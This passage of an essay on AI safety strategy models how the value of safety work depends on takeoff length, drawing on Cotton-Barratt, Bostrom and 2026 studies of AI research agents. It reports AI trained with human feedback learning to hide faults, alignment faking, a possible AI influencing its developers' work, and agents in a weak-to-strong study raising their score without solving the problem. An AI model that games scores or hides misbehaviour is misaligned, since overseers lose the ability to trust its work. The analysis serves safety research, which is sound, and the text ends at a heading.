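In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) applies the same reasoning to money. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks it should be 30 to 50 per cent, because other likely donors also own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow too, and many have not started giving. A donor who gave a billion dollars this year might provide half of all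 the philanthropic funding. If the donor waited until the billion had become ten billion, the total might be a trillion dollars a year, and the donor's share would be 1 per cent.

If the good a donor does is proportional to that share, waiting makes the gift ten times bigger but one-fiftieth as useful. This again assumes that returns diminish steeply. If AI had more useful work to do than a trillion dollars could fund, ten billion dollars would do about ten times as much good as one billion, whatever other people spent. Carol N's point that new organisations need calendar time to grow and earn trust does not depend on this assumption. It favours early spending on whatever will be able to absorb money later.

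The slow view is easier to defend if other people's work turns out to be misdirected. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this case in reply to Shlegeris. He agreed that many alignment problems will appear early in a slow takeoff, but expected companies to train their systems to hide them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, rewards an AI for answers that people rate highly, so it can reward answers that look right but are wrong. Customers complain only about faults they notice, so companies have an incentive to keep adjusting a product until no faults are visible, but little incentive to fix any that remain.

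Facebook's news feed was the example in the discussion. Users disliked a feed designed to get clicks, and in Wentworth's account Facebook moved to other measures of success. A feed that shows people only what they agree with is harder to correct, because each user is satisfied with it. Outsiders eventually noticed that problem, so it was not truly hidden, but Wentworth suspected there were worse problems that nobody had connected to the feed.

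One commenter in the thread replied to him that people do learn from what they see. The public would notice that widely used AI systems were slightly misaligned, and small disasters would make the larger risk more obvious. Many people had already become more worried over the previous five years by watching AI improve. Another commenter was less reassured, because a company might make a self-driving car behave by adding many separate patches and learn almost nothing that applied to a system of general intelligence. Such industrial work would count towards the total amount of safety work but wouldn't be useful.

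There is now some evidence on both sides. Two and a half years after Cotra warned that AI trained not to misbehave may learn to hide its misbehaviour better, Wiblin said research had more or less borne this out. That supports Wentworth's account of how problems become hidden. But researchers did find the hidden behaviour, and Wiblin described AI that only pretends to be aligned as a completely mainstream topic, so the concealment has not kept people from worrying about it. These findings don't show whether companies will pay to remove faults that customers never see.

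Addison expects the leading companies to have growing economic reasons to ignore safety in a slow takeoff. A commenter called Mauricio objected that a slow takeoff also leaves time for small and medium-sized accidents to lead to new regulations and lost customers, and that companies expecting this would have a reason to take some care beforehand. Addison replied that if safe systems cost 10 per cent more to build, a few small laboratories might be persuaded to pay, but the managers of a trillion-dollar company would fight hard to protect 10 per cent of their budget, and only a lot of public pressure would move them. Accidents might create some of that pressure, but only over the kinds of failure that show up early, and Wentworth was concerned about the other kinds.

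If Wentworth is right, a slow takeoff is more dangerous than it looks, and leverage in it is higher. The few people looking for hidden faults would have years to use their results, and few others would be doing the same work. There would still be more safety work overall, but most of it would address the wrong problems.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to three assumptions.

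| Point in dispute | Leverage greatest in fast takeoffs | Leverage greatest in intermediate takeoffs | Leverage greatest in slow takeoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How returns diminish | Early units of work do by far the most good | Extra work matters most while the outcome is still open | Later work still does a lot of good, partly because it is better informed |
| What people can do during takeoff | Very little, so built-in safeguards decide the outcome | Use what they have prepared, but not replace what is missing | Learn, buy AI labour and get solutions adopted, all of which take years |
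| How fast others mobilise | Very fast, whenever takeoff gives them time | Within a few years | Slowly, or on the wrong problems |

A person can combine the three answers from different columns. Someone might think that returns diminish steeply but that others mobilise very slowly. The total amount of work would then be nearly the same in a one-month takeoff as in a five-year one, so steep returns would give little reason to prefer the shorter takeoff. Built-in safeguards would have about equal leverage in both, while anything that takes time to use would have more in the longer one. Mobilisation matters most to someone who thinks returns diminish steeply, because a large contribution from others then most reduces the value of one's own.

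The table does not cover how likely each takeoff is, which is easily confused with the points it does cover. In the comments on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, one reader suggested that the best takeoffs to focus on might be those lasting a few years, mainly because the reader found takeoffs of months, days or hours improbable. This suggestion is close to the conclusion of the argument for intermediate takeoffs, but it rests mainly on likelihood. The same reader thought that the first people to shape how society approaches a slow takeoff might have an important advantage, which is a claim about leverage and favours the slow view. The person who replied said that the choice depends on both leverage and likelihood, and planned a more quantitative analysis of which beliefs about the two lead to which kind of work.

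## When the arithmetic gives a peak in the middle

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) works out which beliefs about leverage and likelihood favour which kind of safety work, but it compares timelines, setting work for AI that arrives within twenty years against work for AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. The paper doesn't apply this reasoning to takeoff length. Doing so seems fair to try, because the central step is to estimate what an extra unit of work is worth when other people are working too, and this doesn't depend on why the others have more or less time. On its own, that step favours the fastest takeoffs. A peak in the middle also requires assuming either that work takes time to use or that the first units of work achieve very little.

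### Why an extra unit is worth about 1/x

Nobody knows how much work it would take to make advanced AI safe, even to the nearest factor of ten. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt contrasts such problems with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost we could estimate fairly well. He assumes that a problem stays unsolved until people have put in some fixed amount of work, which nobody knows beforehand.

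Suppose it could be anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each factor of ten in that range is equally likely. The work that takes the total from 10 to 100 then has a one-in-four chance of reaching the solution. So does the work that takes it from 10,000 to 100,000, which costs a thousand times as much. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total, and every doubling adds the same amount. (The earlier estimate that work has 200 times as much leverage in a fast takeoff relied on this assumption.)

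The value of one more unit of work is therefore proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people will have done by the time they need the solution. In the example, one more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success if the total is 100, and about 0.001 points if it is 10,000. If people have already done 100 researcher-years without success, they can rule out the easiest possibilities. That raises the 0.11 to about 0.14 but doesn't change the general pattern.

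AI safety consists of many problems. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that a field should also show logarithmic returns if the difficulties of its problems range smoothly over several factors of ten, the harder problems are no more valuable on average than the easier ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, they then solve about the same number with each tenfold increase in work. He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. AI safety may also fail to meet the condition about single discoveries, since one unsolved problem could be enough to cause a catastrophe however many others people had solved. In that case the model of a single problem is probably the better guide.

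### Early AI against late AI

Cotton-Barratt multiplies three ratios to compare the value of an extra unit of work on early AI with one on late AI:

value for early AI ÷ value for late AI = (likelihood of early AI ÷ likelihood of late AI) × (relevance of today's work to early AI ÷ its relevance to late AI) × (total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is early)

The calculation includes a relevance ratio because people have a better idea of what will be useful for systems that will arrive soon. The ratio of total work has late AI in the numerator because each extra unit of work is worth less as the total rises. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, supplied guesses for each ratio and for another used in a different model.

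| Ratio | Number of guesses | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, early to late | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time of need, late to early | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the median guesses for the three ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work would therefore do about three times as much good if it was aimed at early AI, even though the researchers thought early AI less than a quarter as likely. The guesses vary too widely to put much weight on this result. Multiplying the lowest guess for each ratio gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that using a different person's guesses might reverse the conclusion.

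The calculation also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. This is doubtful, since a researcher might attract students or funding, so he tries the opposite extreme. In his growth model, existing work on each problem leads to more work, so the total grows exponentially, and someone who makes it 1 per cent larger today makes it 1 per cent larger permanently. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1 per cent is worth the same no matter when people need the solution. The comparison then depends only on how likely each problem is and how easily someone can add 1 per cent to the work on it, which depends on how much work there has been so far. Using the medians, work on early AI is worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as work on late AI, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable.

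Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to be between them. He is more confident that neither kind of work is better by several factors of ten, so a very good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical opportunity in the other.

Forethought has since found that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage if full automation of AI research is two to ten years away, which is a middle peak for timelines. But that peak comes partly from estimates of how good the future would be on each timeline, so it isn't evidence of a peak for takeoff lengths.

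### From timelines to takeoff length

Leverage excludes likelihood, so it depends on only two of the three ratios. The relevance ratio is probably closer to 1 for takeoff lengths than for timelines, because people working today are equally far from the start of a fast takeoff and a slow one. If anything, it favours fast takeoffs, because AI systems have longer to change in a slow one before the most dangerous systems arrive.

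The remaining factor is the total amount of work, x. A longer takeoff gives others more time to contribute, which raises x and lowers 1/x. Leverage is then highest when takeoff is instantaneous and falls steadily as takeoff gets longer, with no peak in the middle. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already reached this conclusion without a formula.

The growth model doesn't produce a peak either. If a researcher makes the field 1 per cent larger before takeoff, and it stays 1 per cent larger however much it grows, the researcher's leverage is the same whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years.

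Both versions assume that people can use whatever work exists when takeoff begins. That may be true of a built-in safeguard, but it is false of readiness if takeoff is short enough, as the example of the agreement on computing power showed.

### Adding the time it takes to use the work

A simple formula can include this. It is an illustration made up for the purpose, not a published result, and its form is a matter of convenience:

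V = [T/(T + L)] × [1/(1 + T/D)]

T is the length of takeoff, L the activation time and D the mobilisation time, all in months. V is leverage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean people could use the preparation fully and nobody else had added any work.

Usability is measured by T/(T + L), where T is the length of takeoff and L is the activation time. It is one half when the two are equal and approaches 1 as takeoff lengthens. The gradual rise makes sense if nobody knows precisely how long a preparation will take to work. L is then the length of takeoff that gives the preparation an even chance of working in time.

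The factor 1/(1 + T/D) measures crowding and is another form of Cotton-Barratt's 1/x. If others add work at a steady rate, the total is twice its starting level after one mobilisation time and three times that level after two. An extra unit of early work is therefore worth half of what it would have been worth without their additions after one mobilisation time, and a third after two.

Suppose that L is 6 months and D is 24 months. Both are placeholders.

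| Length of takeoff | Usability | Crowding | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 3 months | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 12 months | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 24 months | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 48 months | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 12 years | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Leverage peaks when takeoff lasts 12 months. The formula can be rearranged as V = D/(L + D + T + LD/T), where the length of takeoff, T, appears only in T + LD/T. That sum is smallest, and V therefore largest, when T is the square root of L × D. Here L × D is 144, so T is 12.

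Preparation has the same leverage in a one-month takeoff as in a twelve-year one. In one month, hardly anybody else contributes, but people almost never get to use the preparation. In twelve years, they can nearly always use it, but its share of the total work is a seventh of what it might have been.

The peak is broad. Takeoffs lasting from six months to two years all have at least 90 per cent of the maximum leverage, and those lasting from about two months to a little over six years have at least half. Even if all these numbers are right, there is almost no reason to plan for a takeoff of twelve months in particular, and a small difference in how likely two lengths are could outweigh the difference in leverage. The formula is more informative about extremes, such as a takeoff of one week, for which V is about 0.04.

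If L is zero, the usability term drops out and leverage is 1/(1 + T/D), which is highest for the shortest takeoffs. This is the fast view, and on these assumptions it is correct for any safeguard that works instantly. If D is unlimited, so that others never add anything, leverage is T/(T + L). This rises from 0.67 in a one-year takeoff to 0.95 in a ten-year one and never falls, which is the slow view.

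The growth model has the same effect as an unlimited D, because work that multiplies along with the field never gets crowded out. Most real work is presumably somewhere in between, with some influence on what others do later. Suppose an early researcher's contribution grows by 50 per cent when others increase the total by 100 per cent. With the same L and D, the peak moves from 12 months to about 29, but the curve beyond it is nearly flat, with V falling only from 0.60 at the peak to 0.55 in a takeoff of twelve years. Someone who mainly brings others into the field therefore has less reason to focus on intermediate takeoffs than someone who writes an emergency plan.

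### How the peak moves

| Activation time (L) | Mobilisation time (D) | Takeoff with the most leverage | V at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 24 months | About 2.4 months | 0.83 |
| 1 month | 24 months | About 5 months | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0.25 |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 0.44 |
| 6 months | 8 years | 24 months | 0.64 |
| 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 0.25 |
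| 24 months | 10 years | About 4.5 years | 0.48 |

Because of the square root, an error in L or D moves the peak less than proportionally. If the true activation time is four times the estimate, the peak moves to a takeoff only twice as long. If "a few months to a few years" means three months to four years, and the mobilisation time is 24 months, the peak stays inside that range as long as the activation time is between about eleven days and eight years.

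The height of the peak is more sensitive. When the two durations are equal, others have doubled the work by the time the preparation has an even chance of being ready. V never gets above 0.25, so early work isn't worth much even at the peak. The case for intermediate takeoffs depends on preparations that people can use considerably sooner than others can replace them.

Mobilisation time is also easy to get wrong, because it depends on how the extra work arrives. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a slow takeoff brings 200 times as much safety work as existed before, and that it does so over ten years. If the work arrives at a steady rate, the mobilisation time is only 18 days, and with a six-month activation time the peak is at about two months. If the work instead grows exponentially to the same total, the first doubling takes nearly 16 months, and the peak is at about nine months.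 Concern probably spreads through society more like the exponential case, so the response could be weak in the first year even if it eventually becomes very large.

Cotton-Barratt points out, in discussing timelines, that when the total amount of future work, x, is uncertain, the right quantity to use is the average of 1/x rather than 1 divided by the average of x. The same applies here, so cases in which others do very little count heavily. Suppose the mobilisation time is equally likely to be 6 months or 96 months. The peak moves only from 12 months to about 15, but V in a twelve-year takeoff rises from 0.14 to 0.21, almost entirely because others might be slow. Uncertainty about other people therefore makes long takeoffs a somewhat better target than a single best guess would suggest.

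### Other assumptions about usability and returns

Choosing a different form for the formula would change the results for long takeoffs more than it would change the position of the peak. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping L at 6 months and D at 24 months.

| Assumption | Takeoff with the most leverage | Leverage in a twelve-year takeoff, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The formula above | 12 months | 31 per cent |
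| The preparation does nothing for six months, then works fully | 6 months | 18 per cent |
| The preparation does good in proportion to the share of takeoff left after its first six months | 19 months | 36 per cent |
| Others' work doubles every 24 months | 12 months | 3 per cent |
| Extra units lose their value more slowly as the total grows | 25 months | 75 per cent |

If a preparation becomes usable all at once, the best takeoff is the shortest one that gives it time to do so, and the mobilisation time doesn't affect where the peak is. The square-root rule depends on usability rising gradually.

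The last row drops logarithmic returns. According to the essay *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it described a different model for GiveWell, which recommends charities. In that model the value of an extra unit is proportional to x^−0.375, where x is the total so far. Doubling the total lowers the value of the next unit by about 23 per cent, whereas under logarithmic returns it would halve. There is no particular reason to think AI safety resembles those charities, but the exponent shows the effect of returns that diminish more slowly. The peak moves to about two years, and after that the curve is so flat that someone could reasonably aim at almost any longer takeoff. Cotton-Barratt himself warns that the results of his models depend quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption.

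All five peaks are between six months and about two years. This somewhat supports the argument about intermediate takeoffs, though the peaks fall there because of the values chosen for L and D.

### A peak from an S-shaped curve

Leverage can also peak in the middle when preparations need no time to take effect, if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve like the one raised in the comments on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay. A standard S-curve shows how far to the left of the middle the most valuable work lies, and when the peak disappears altogether:

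P = x^k/(x^k + c^k)

P is the chance of success, x is the total work, c is the amount of work that gives an even chance, and k is how steep the curve is. The earlier example with 10, 100 and 1,000 units used this curve with c = 100 and k = 2.

One more unit of work adds (k/x) × P × (1 − P) to the chance of success. P × (1 − P) is largest when success is 50 per cent likely, which is why people expect the most valuable work to be in the middle. But 1/x falls as x grows, so an extra unit adds the most when the chance of success is still below 50 per cent. If k is 1 or less, the first units do the most good and there is no peak inside the range. If k is greater than 1, the peak comes where P equals (k − 1)/(2k), which is 25 per cent when k is 2, 37.5 per cent when k is 4 and 45 per cent when k is 10. In the earlier example, an extra unit adds the most at about 58 units, where it adds 0.65 percentage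 points, compared with 0.5 at 100 units.

A related model in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) puts the peak at exactly 50 per cent. In that model, each unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) by the same amount. In the formula above, each doubling of total effort shifts the log-odds by the same amount, so later units have less effect. That formula seems more suitable for comparing takeoffs in which the total amount of work might differ a hundredfold.

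Forethought's model is more useful because it distinguishes between two situations in which someone might estimate a 50 per cent chance of success. In its example, someone is campaigning for a bill in a city council. If the council members are undecided, lobbying might change the result. If the mayor has already taken a strong public position and most members will follow it, a campaigner who doesn't know which side the mayor is on may still put the chance at 50 per cent, but lobbying will probably achieve little. The expected effect of a unit of effort is proportional to m(1 − m) − v, where m is one's average estimate of the chance and v is the variance, which measures how far the true chance might be from m.

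The same problem arises for takeoff. Suppose someone thinks an intermediate takeoff has a 50 per cent chance of going well. If the true chance is 50 per cent, m(1 − m) is 0.25 and there is nothing to subtract. If the true chance is either 5 per cent or 95 per cent and they can't tell which, the subtraction leaves 0.0475, about a fifth as much. So the third premise of the argument requires that extra work could change how an intermediate takeoff turns out, not just that people are unsure how it would turn out.

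### How much one must know to get an S-curve

Cotton-Barratt's essay on unknown difficulty can be used to set a rough threshold for how well someone must understand a problem before expecting a curve that is S-shaped on an ordinary axis. He suggests that people don't know a problem's order of magnitude if they give no tenfold range of difficulty more than a 30 per cent chance, though he describes that figure as adjustable.

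If the S-curve comes from uncertainty about a fixed difficulty, its steepness depends on how confident people are about that difficulty. A k of 1 requires them to give about a 52 per cent chance to a single tenfold range, and a k of 2 requires about 82 per cent. Someone who only just passes Cotton-Barratt's test has a k of about 0.54, far too low for a peak. People who don't know how hard AI safety is to within a factor of ten should therefore expect the earliest units of work to be the most valuable, as in the fast view, unless they rely on activation time for the peak.

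Sometimes we know more than that about how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a problem of completely unknown difficulty with a repetitive part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work. Nobody can succeed with less than 1,000 units, so extra work that leaves the total at 500 achieves nothing. AI safety might be like this if any solution would need a large and predictable amount of testing. He also considers a problem that people could certainly solve by a slow method that takes 100,000 units, but might solve sooner by a quicker one. Returns would then be roughly logarithmic until the total neared 100,000, where they would jump. This would put a peak of leverage in takeoffs long enough to bring the total close to that amount.

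A steep curve does not always favour intermediate takeoffs, because the position of the peak depends on how much work people have done by the time takeoff begins. These examples keep k at 2 and the mobilisation time at 24 months, and assume at first that preparations take effect at once. If an even chance of success requires twice the work that exists at the start, leverage peaks in a takeoff of just under four months. If it requires ten times as much, the peak is at about nine and a half years. If the existing work already gives better than a 25 per cent chance of success, there is no peak in the middle, and leverage is highest in the fastest takeoffs. Adding a six-month activation time moves the four-month peak to about sixteen months, but it matters little when the problem requires ten times the existing work, because that peak moves only to about ten years.

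## How much safety work can be done during takeoff

The formulas for leverage give the value of an extra unit of work, but not how much work people could do between AGI and superintelligence. A month of research just after AGI arrives might also achieve far more than a month several years later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) includes this difference in a model of how long people should wait before launching AGI once they can. The model also gives a rough idea of what they could do in takeoffs of different lengths.

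### Bostrom's phases

In the model, launching AGI today would carry some risk of killing everyone, and safety work lowers that risk by a certain percentage each year. The percentage depends on what researchers have to work with.

| Phase | What researchers can do | Length | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study earlier systems and develop theory, without knowing how AGI will work | 0 to 20 years | 5 or 10 per cent |
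| 2a | Study AGI itself, look for ways it fails and build in oversight | 0.3 years | 70 per cent |
| 2b | Continue with help from advanced AI, after making the easiest improvements | 1 year | 25 per cent |
| 2c | Work on harder problems, at about the same pace as before AGI | 5 years | 5 or 10 per cent |
| 2d | Do fundamental research or design new kinds of AI | Unlimited | 2 per cent |

Bostrom calls the burst of progress in phase 2a a "safety windfall". Risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year during this phase, but the phase lasts only 3.6 months, so it removes about 30 per cent of the risk. Phase 2b removes a quarter of what remains, so after sixteen months 52 per cent of the risk at AGI's arrival is left. The five years of phase 2c reduce this only to 40 per cent, or to 31 per cent at the faster of the two rates.

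These phases are assumptions. Nobody has measured how fast safety research would progress with an AGI to study, and Bostrom recommends not fixating on the numbers. The order of the phases is plausible, since people learn a lot from having the real system and tend to solve the easiest problems first. But the paper doesn't show that the windfall would last four months rather than two weeks or three years.

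He then calculates the best length for a pause, counting from the day AGI becomes available. The table gives some of his results. The percentages along the top are the risk of launching AGI today, before any of the work in phase 1.

| Phase 1 | 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: AGI is available now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
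| 5 years, at 5 per cent a year | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5 years |
| 10 years, at 5 per cent a year | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years, at 10 per cent a year | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same answers keep appearing because 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years are the ends of phases 2a, 2b and 2c. Progress slows sharply at each of these points, so waiting longer is often not worthwhile. If the windfall lasted a year, many of the shortest pauses would presumably be about a year too.

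Waiting does harm in Bostrom's model because he considers only the welfare of people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without AGI and about 1,400 with it, so with every year of delay, many of them die before they can benefit. He also discounts future years of life by 3 per cent a year. In another version, ordinary death rates fall as soon as AGI is available and the discount rate is 1.5 per cent. The best pause for a 50 per cent risk, with AGI available now, then rises from 1.3 years to 14.9, although the phases of safety research are the same.

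Readers objected that this moral stance leaves out future generations and much of what living people care about, such as not wanting the world to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that it is correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible view. His pause lengths are therefore weak evidence about when safety work has the most leverage. The phases are more useful for judging this because they don't depend on whose welfare counts.

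### One month, one year and ten years

The phases describe a pause after developers have AGI, whereas in a takeoff developers would keep making it more capable. Applying the phases to takeoff therefore assumes that what researchers learn from the first AGI is still true of its successors, which is probably too optimistic.

To see how much readiness helps under that assumption, suppose the risk is 50 per cent when AGI arrives. Prepared researchers start work the same day, while unprepared ones need three months to get access to the system, hire people and agree on who is in charge. Both groups then go through the same phases. The three-month figure is invented, and phase 2c runs at 5 per cent a year.

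| Length of takeoff | Risk left if prepared | Risk left if unprepared | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 45.2 per cent | 50.0 per cent | 4.8 |
| 3 months | 37.0 per cent | 50.0 per cent | 13.0 |
| 6 months | 32.9 per cent | 37.0 per cent | 4.1 |
| 1 year | 28.5 per cent | 30.6 per cent | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 18.8 per cent | 18.9 per cent | 0.1 |

Even prepared researchers remove only about a tenth of the risk in a one-month takeoff, but they remove over 40 per cent in a one-year takeoff. Over the next nine years, they remove less than half as many percentage points as in the first year. An average month of work in those years reduces the risk about a fiftieth as much as the first month after AGI.

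Preparation matters most in the three-month takeoff, because unprepared researchers run out of time just as they are ready to begin. Preparation is always most valuable when the takeoff lasts exactly as long as the delay it removes. If unprepared researchers would need two years to get started, preparation would be most valuable in a two-year takeoff. This supports the argument for intermediate takeoffs, provided the delay is between a few months and a few years.

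Bostrom also considers a version in which people don't know a system's risk but can run a new safety test each time their work has cut that risk by another 20 per cent. With his phases, the first test comes after about two months, the second after seven, the third after twenty and the fourth after six years. A one-month takeoff would be over before the first test, and a one-year takeoff would allow two. The tests are also weak, because a system's chance of failing one is the same as its risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five.

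It is less clear that later months would add less in a real takeoff. In Bostrom's model, progress slows because the remaining problems are harder. During takeoff, however, the AI systems helping with the research would keep improving, perhaps faster than the problems got harder. If so, the most productive months would come near the end, and researchers who missed the first three months might not lose much. But if progress stayed at 70 per cent a year throughout, preparation would still matter most in a three-month takeoff, and readiness would still be worth 5.3 percentage points in a one-year takeoff.

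### When the danger is greatest

Bostrom treats the risk as falling from the day AGI arrives, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it first rises and then falls, and is probably greatest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He describes this in terms of a "safety tax", the amount people have to invest in safety, relative to making AI more capable, to stay safe. This is close to the alignment tax that Byrnes discusses.

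The tax is low at first because an AI about as clever as a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to gain enough power to be a major force by itself, or to set up a rival AI laboratory, which would need an enormous amount of computing power and be hard to hide. It might try to influence its developers' work from the inside, but they have far more power than it does and can watch for this.

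Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to have come down again by the time there is strong superintelligence. Researchers, many of them AI systems, would have a lot of practice with dangerous systems and a good theory of how to make them safe. They might know how to build an AI whose thinking is safe by design and needs little supervision. The worst period comes in between, when systems are powerful enough to be very dangerous and the methods for controlling them are still immature.

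Cotton-Barratt also worries that capabilities research could get ahead of safety research in the middle of takeoff. Until AI can do research, both advance at human speed, so neither can get too far ahead. A strong superintelligence could probably do both well, and the balance would depend on how people divided the computing power. In between, AI might be superhuman at some fields of research and poor at others. Safety could be the field that gets ahead, but he thinks capabilities are more likely to, because progress in capabilities may be easier to measure than progress in safety. Good safety research may also take a kind of philosophical judgement that capabilities research doesn't need.

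Cotton-Barratt is not very confident of this. One reader doubted that AI would become good at philosophy by default. If it didn't, some of the danger would last into strong superintelligence. But if Cotton-Barratt is roughly right, the total length of takeoff matters less than the time between the first AI that can help with safety research and the first that is dangerous enough to need it. In a two-year takeoff, that period could last twenty months or only two. The early safety research would also come before the worst danger, so it would be valuable only to the extent that its lessons carried over to more capable systems.

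### Measurements of AI doing research

How much safety work researchers could do in a few months depends heavily on how much AI can help them. Several groups tested this in 2026, and their results differ mainly because they used different kinds of tasks.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI designs experiments and learns from them. They wrote eight new AI research problems, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The AI being tested chose the experiments, and a second AI, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours, over at most five days. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same limits and the same AI programmer. They compared each model with the best human attempt.

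The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The models' computing efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, had not accelerated and was still doubling every 14.6 months.

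All eight problems came with a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them and told the models only that one existed, so the models had to judge their own progress. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts also had access to the score, so the second figure probably understates the model's relative efficiency.

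The models seldom came up with anything fundamentally new. None of their 540 final submissions contained a major component that wasn't already in the literature. But neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so the limit of 40 hours of computing may explain this better than a weakness of AI. Prime Intellect, an AI company that set agents a similar optimisation task without internet access, also found that the best results relied on components close to published ones.

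In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best efforts achieved only 15 per cent of that method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The comparison is demanding because people publish the methods that worked. Most human teams with the same budget might not have matched it either.

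Agents did worst on the most open-ended task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and further credit for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

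More time would probably not have fixed these papers. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished early, with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They had asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Those reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

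These results may already be out of date. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 scored nearly three times as high as Opus 4.8, which was only 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Agents during takeoff will be built on much better systems than any of these.

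### Whether AI helps safety as much as capabilities

AI has done very well on at least one alignment problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which resembles people supervising AI that is cleverer than they are. They scored each method from 0, for no improvement over the weak teacher, to 1, for matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

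The comparison is slightly unfair to the humans. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also raised the score without solving the problem, in ways the researchers had not predicted. The best method carried over to new sets of mathematics and coding questions. But when the researchers tried another top method on a full-sized Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

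AI can speed up safety work a great deal when there is a reliable score to aim for, but many important safety problems don't have one. Researchers can easily measure whether a model has got better at coding, but they have no list of correct answers for checking whether it is hiding its real goals. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main limit on alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Cotton-Barratt suspects that a sufficiently capable AI could do without simple scores. Even if he is right, this would help least in the period he considers most dangerous.

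Good evaluations are the kind of preparation that the argument for intermediate takeoffs relies on, because they take a long time to make but can be used quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing each of their problems, even though success on them was easy to define. If people had a trustworthy measure of an important safety property on the first day of takeoff, thousands of agents could start working on that property the same week. Without the measure, the agents might spend months improving the wrong thing.

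Adding more agents doesn't always help. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions people would pursue but much worse at turning them into specific approaches. Even with groups up to 17 times larger, the agents' performance levelled off well below the human standard. Wen and colleagues found that their agents soon converged on a few approaches unless a person gave each one a different starting direction.

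### What would still take time

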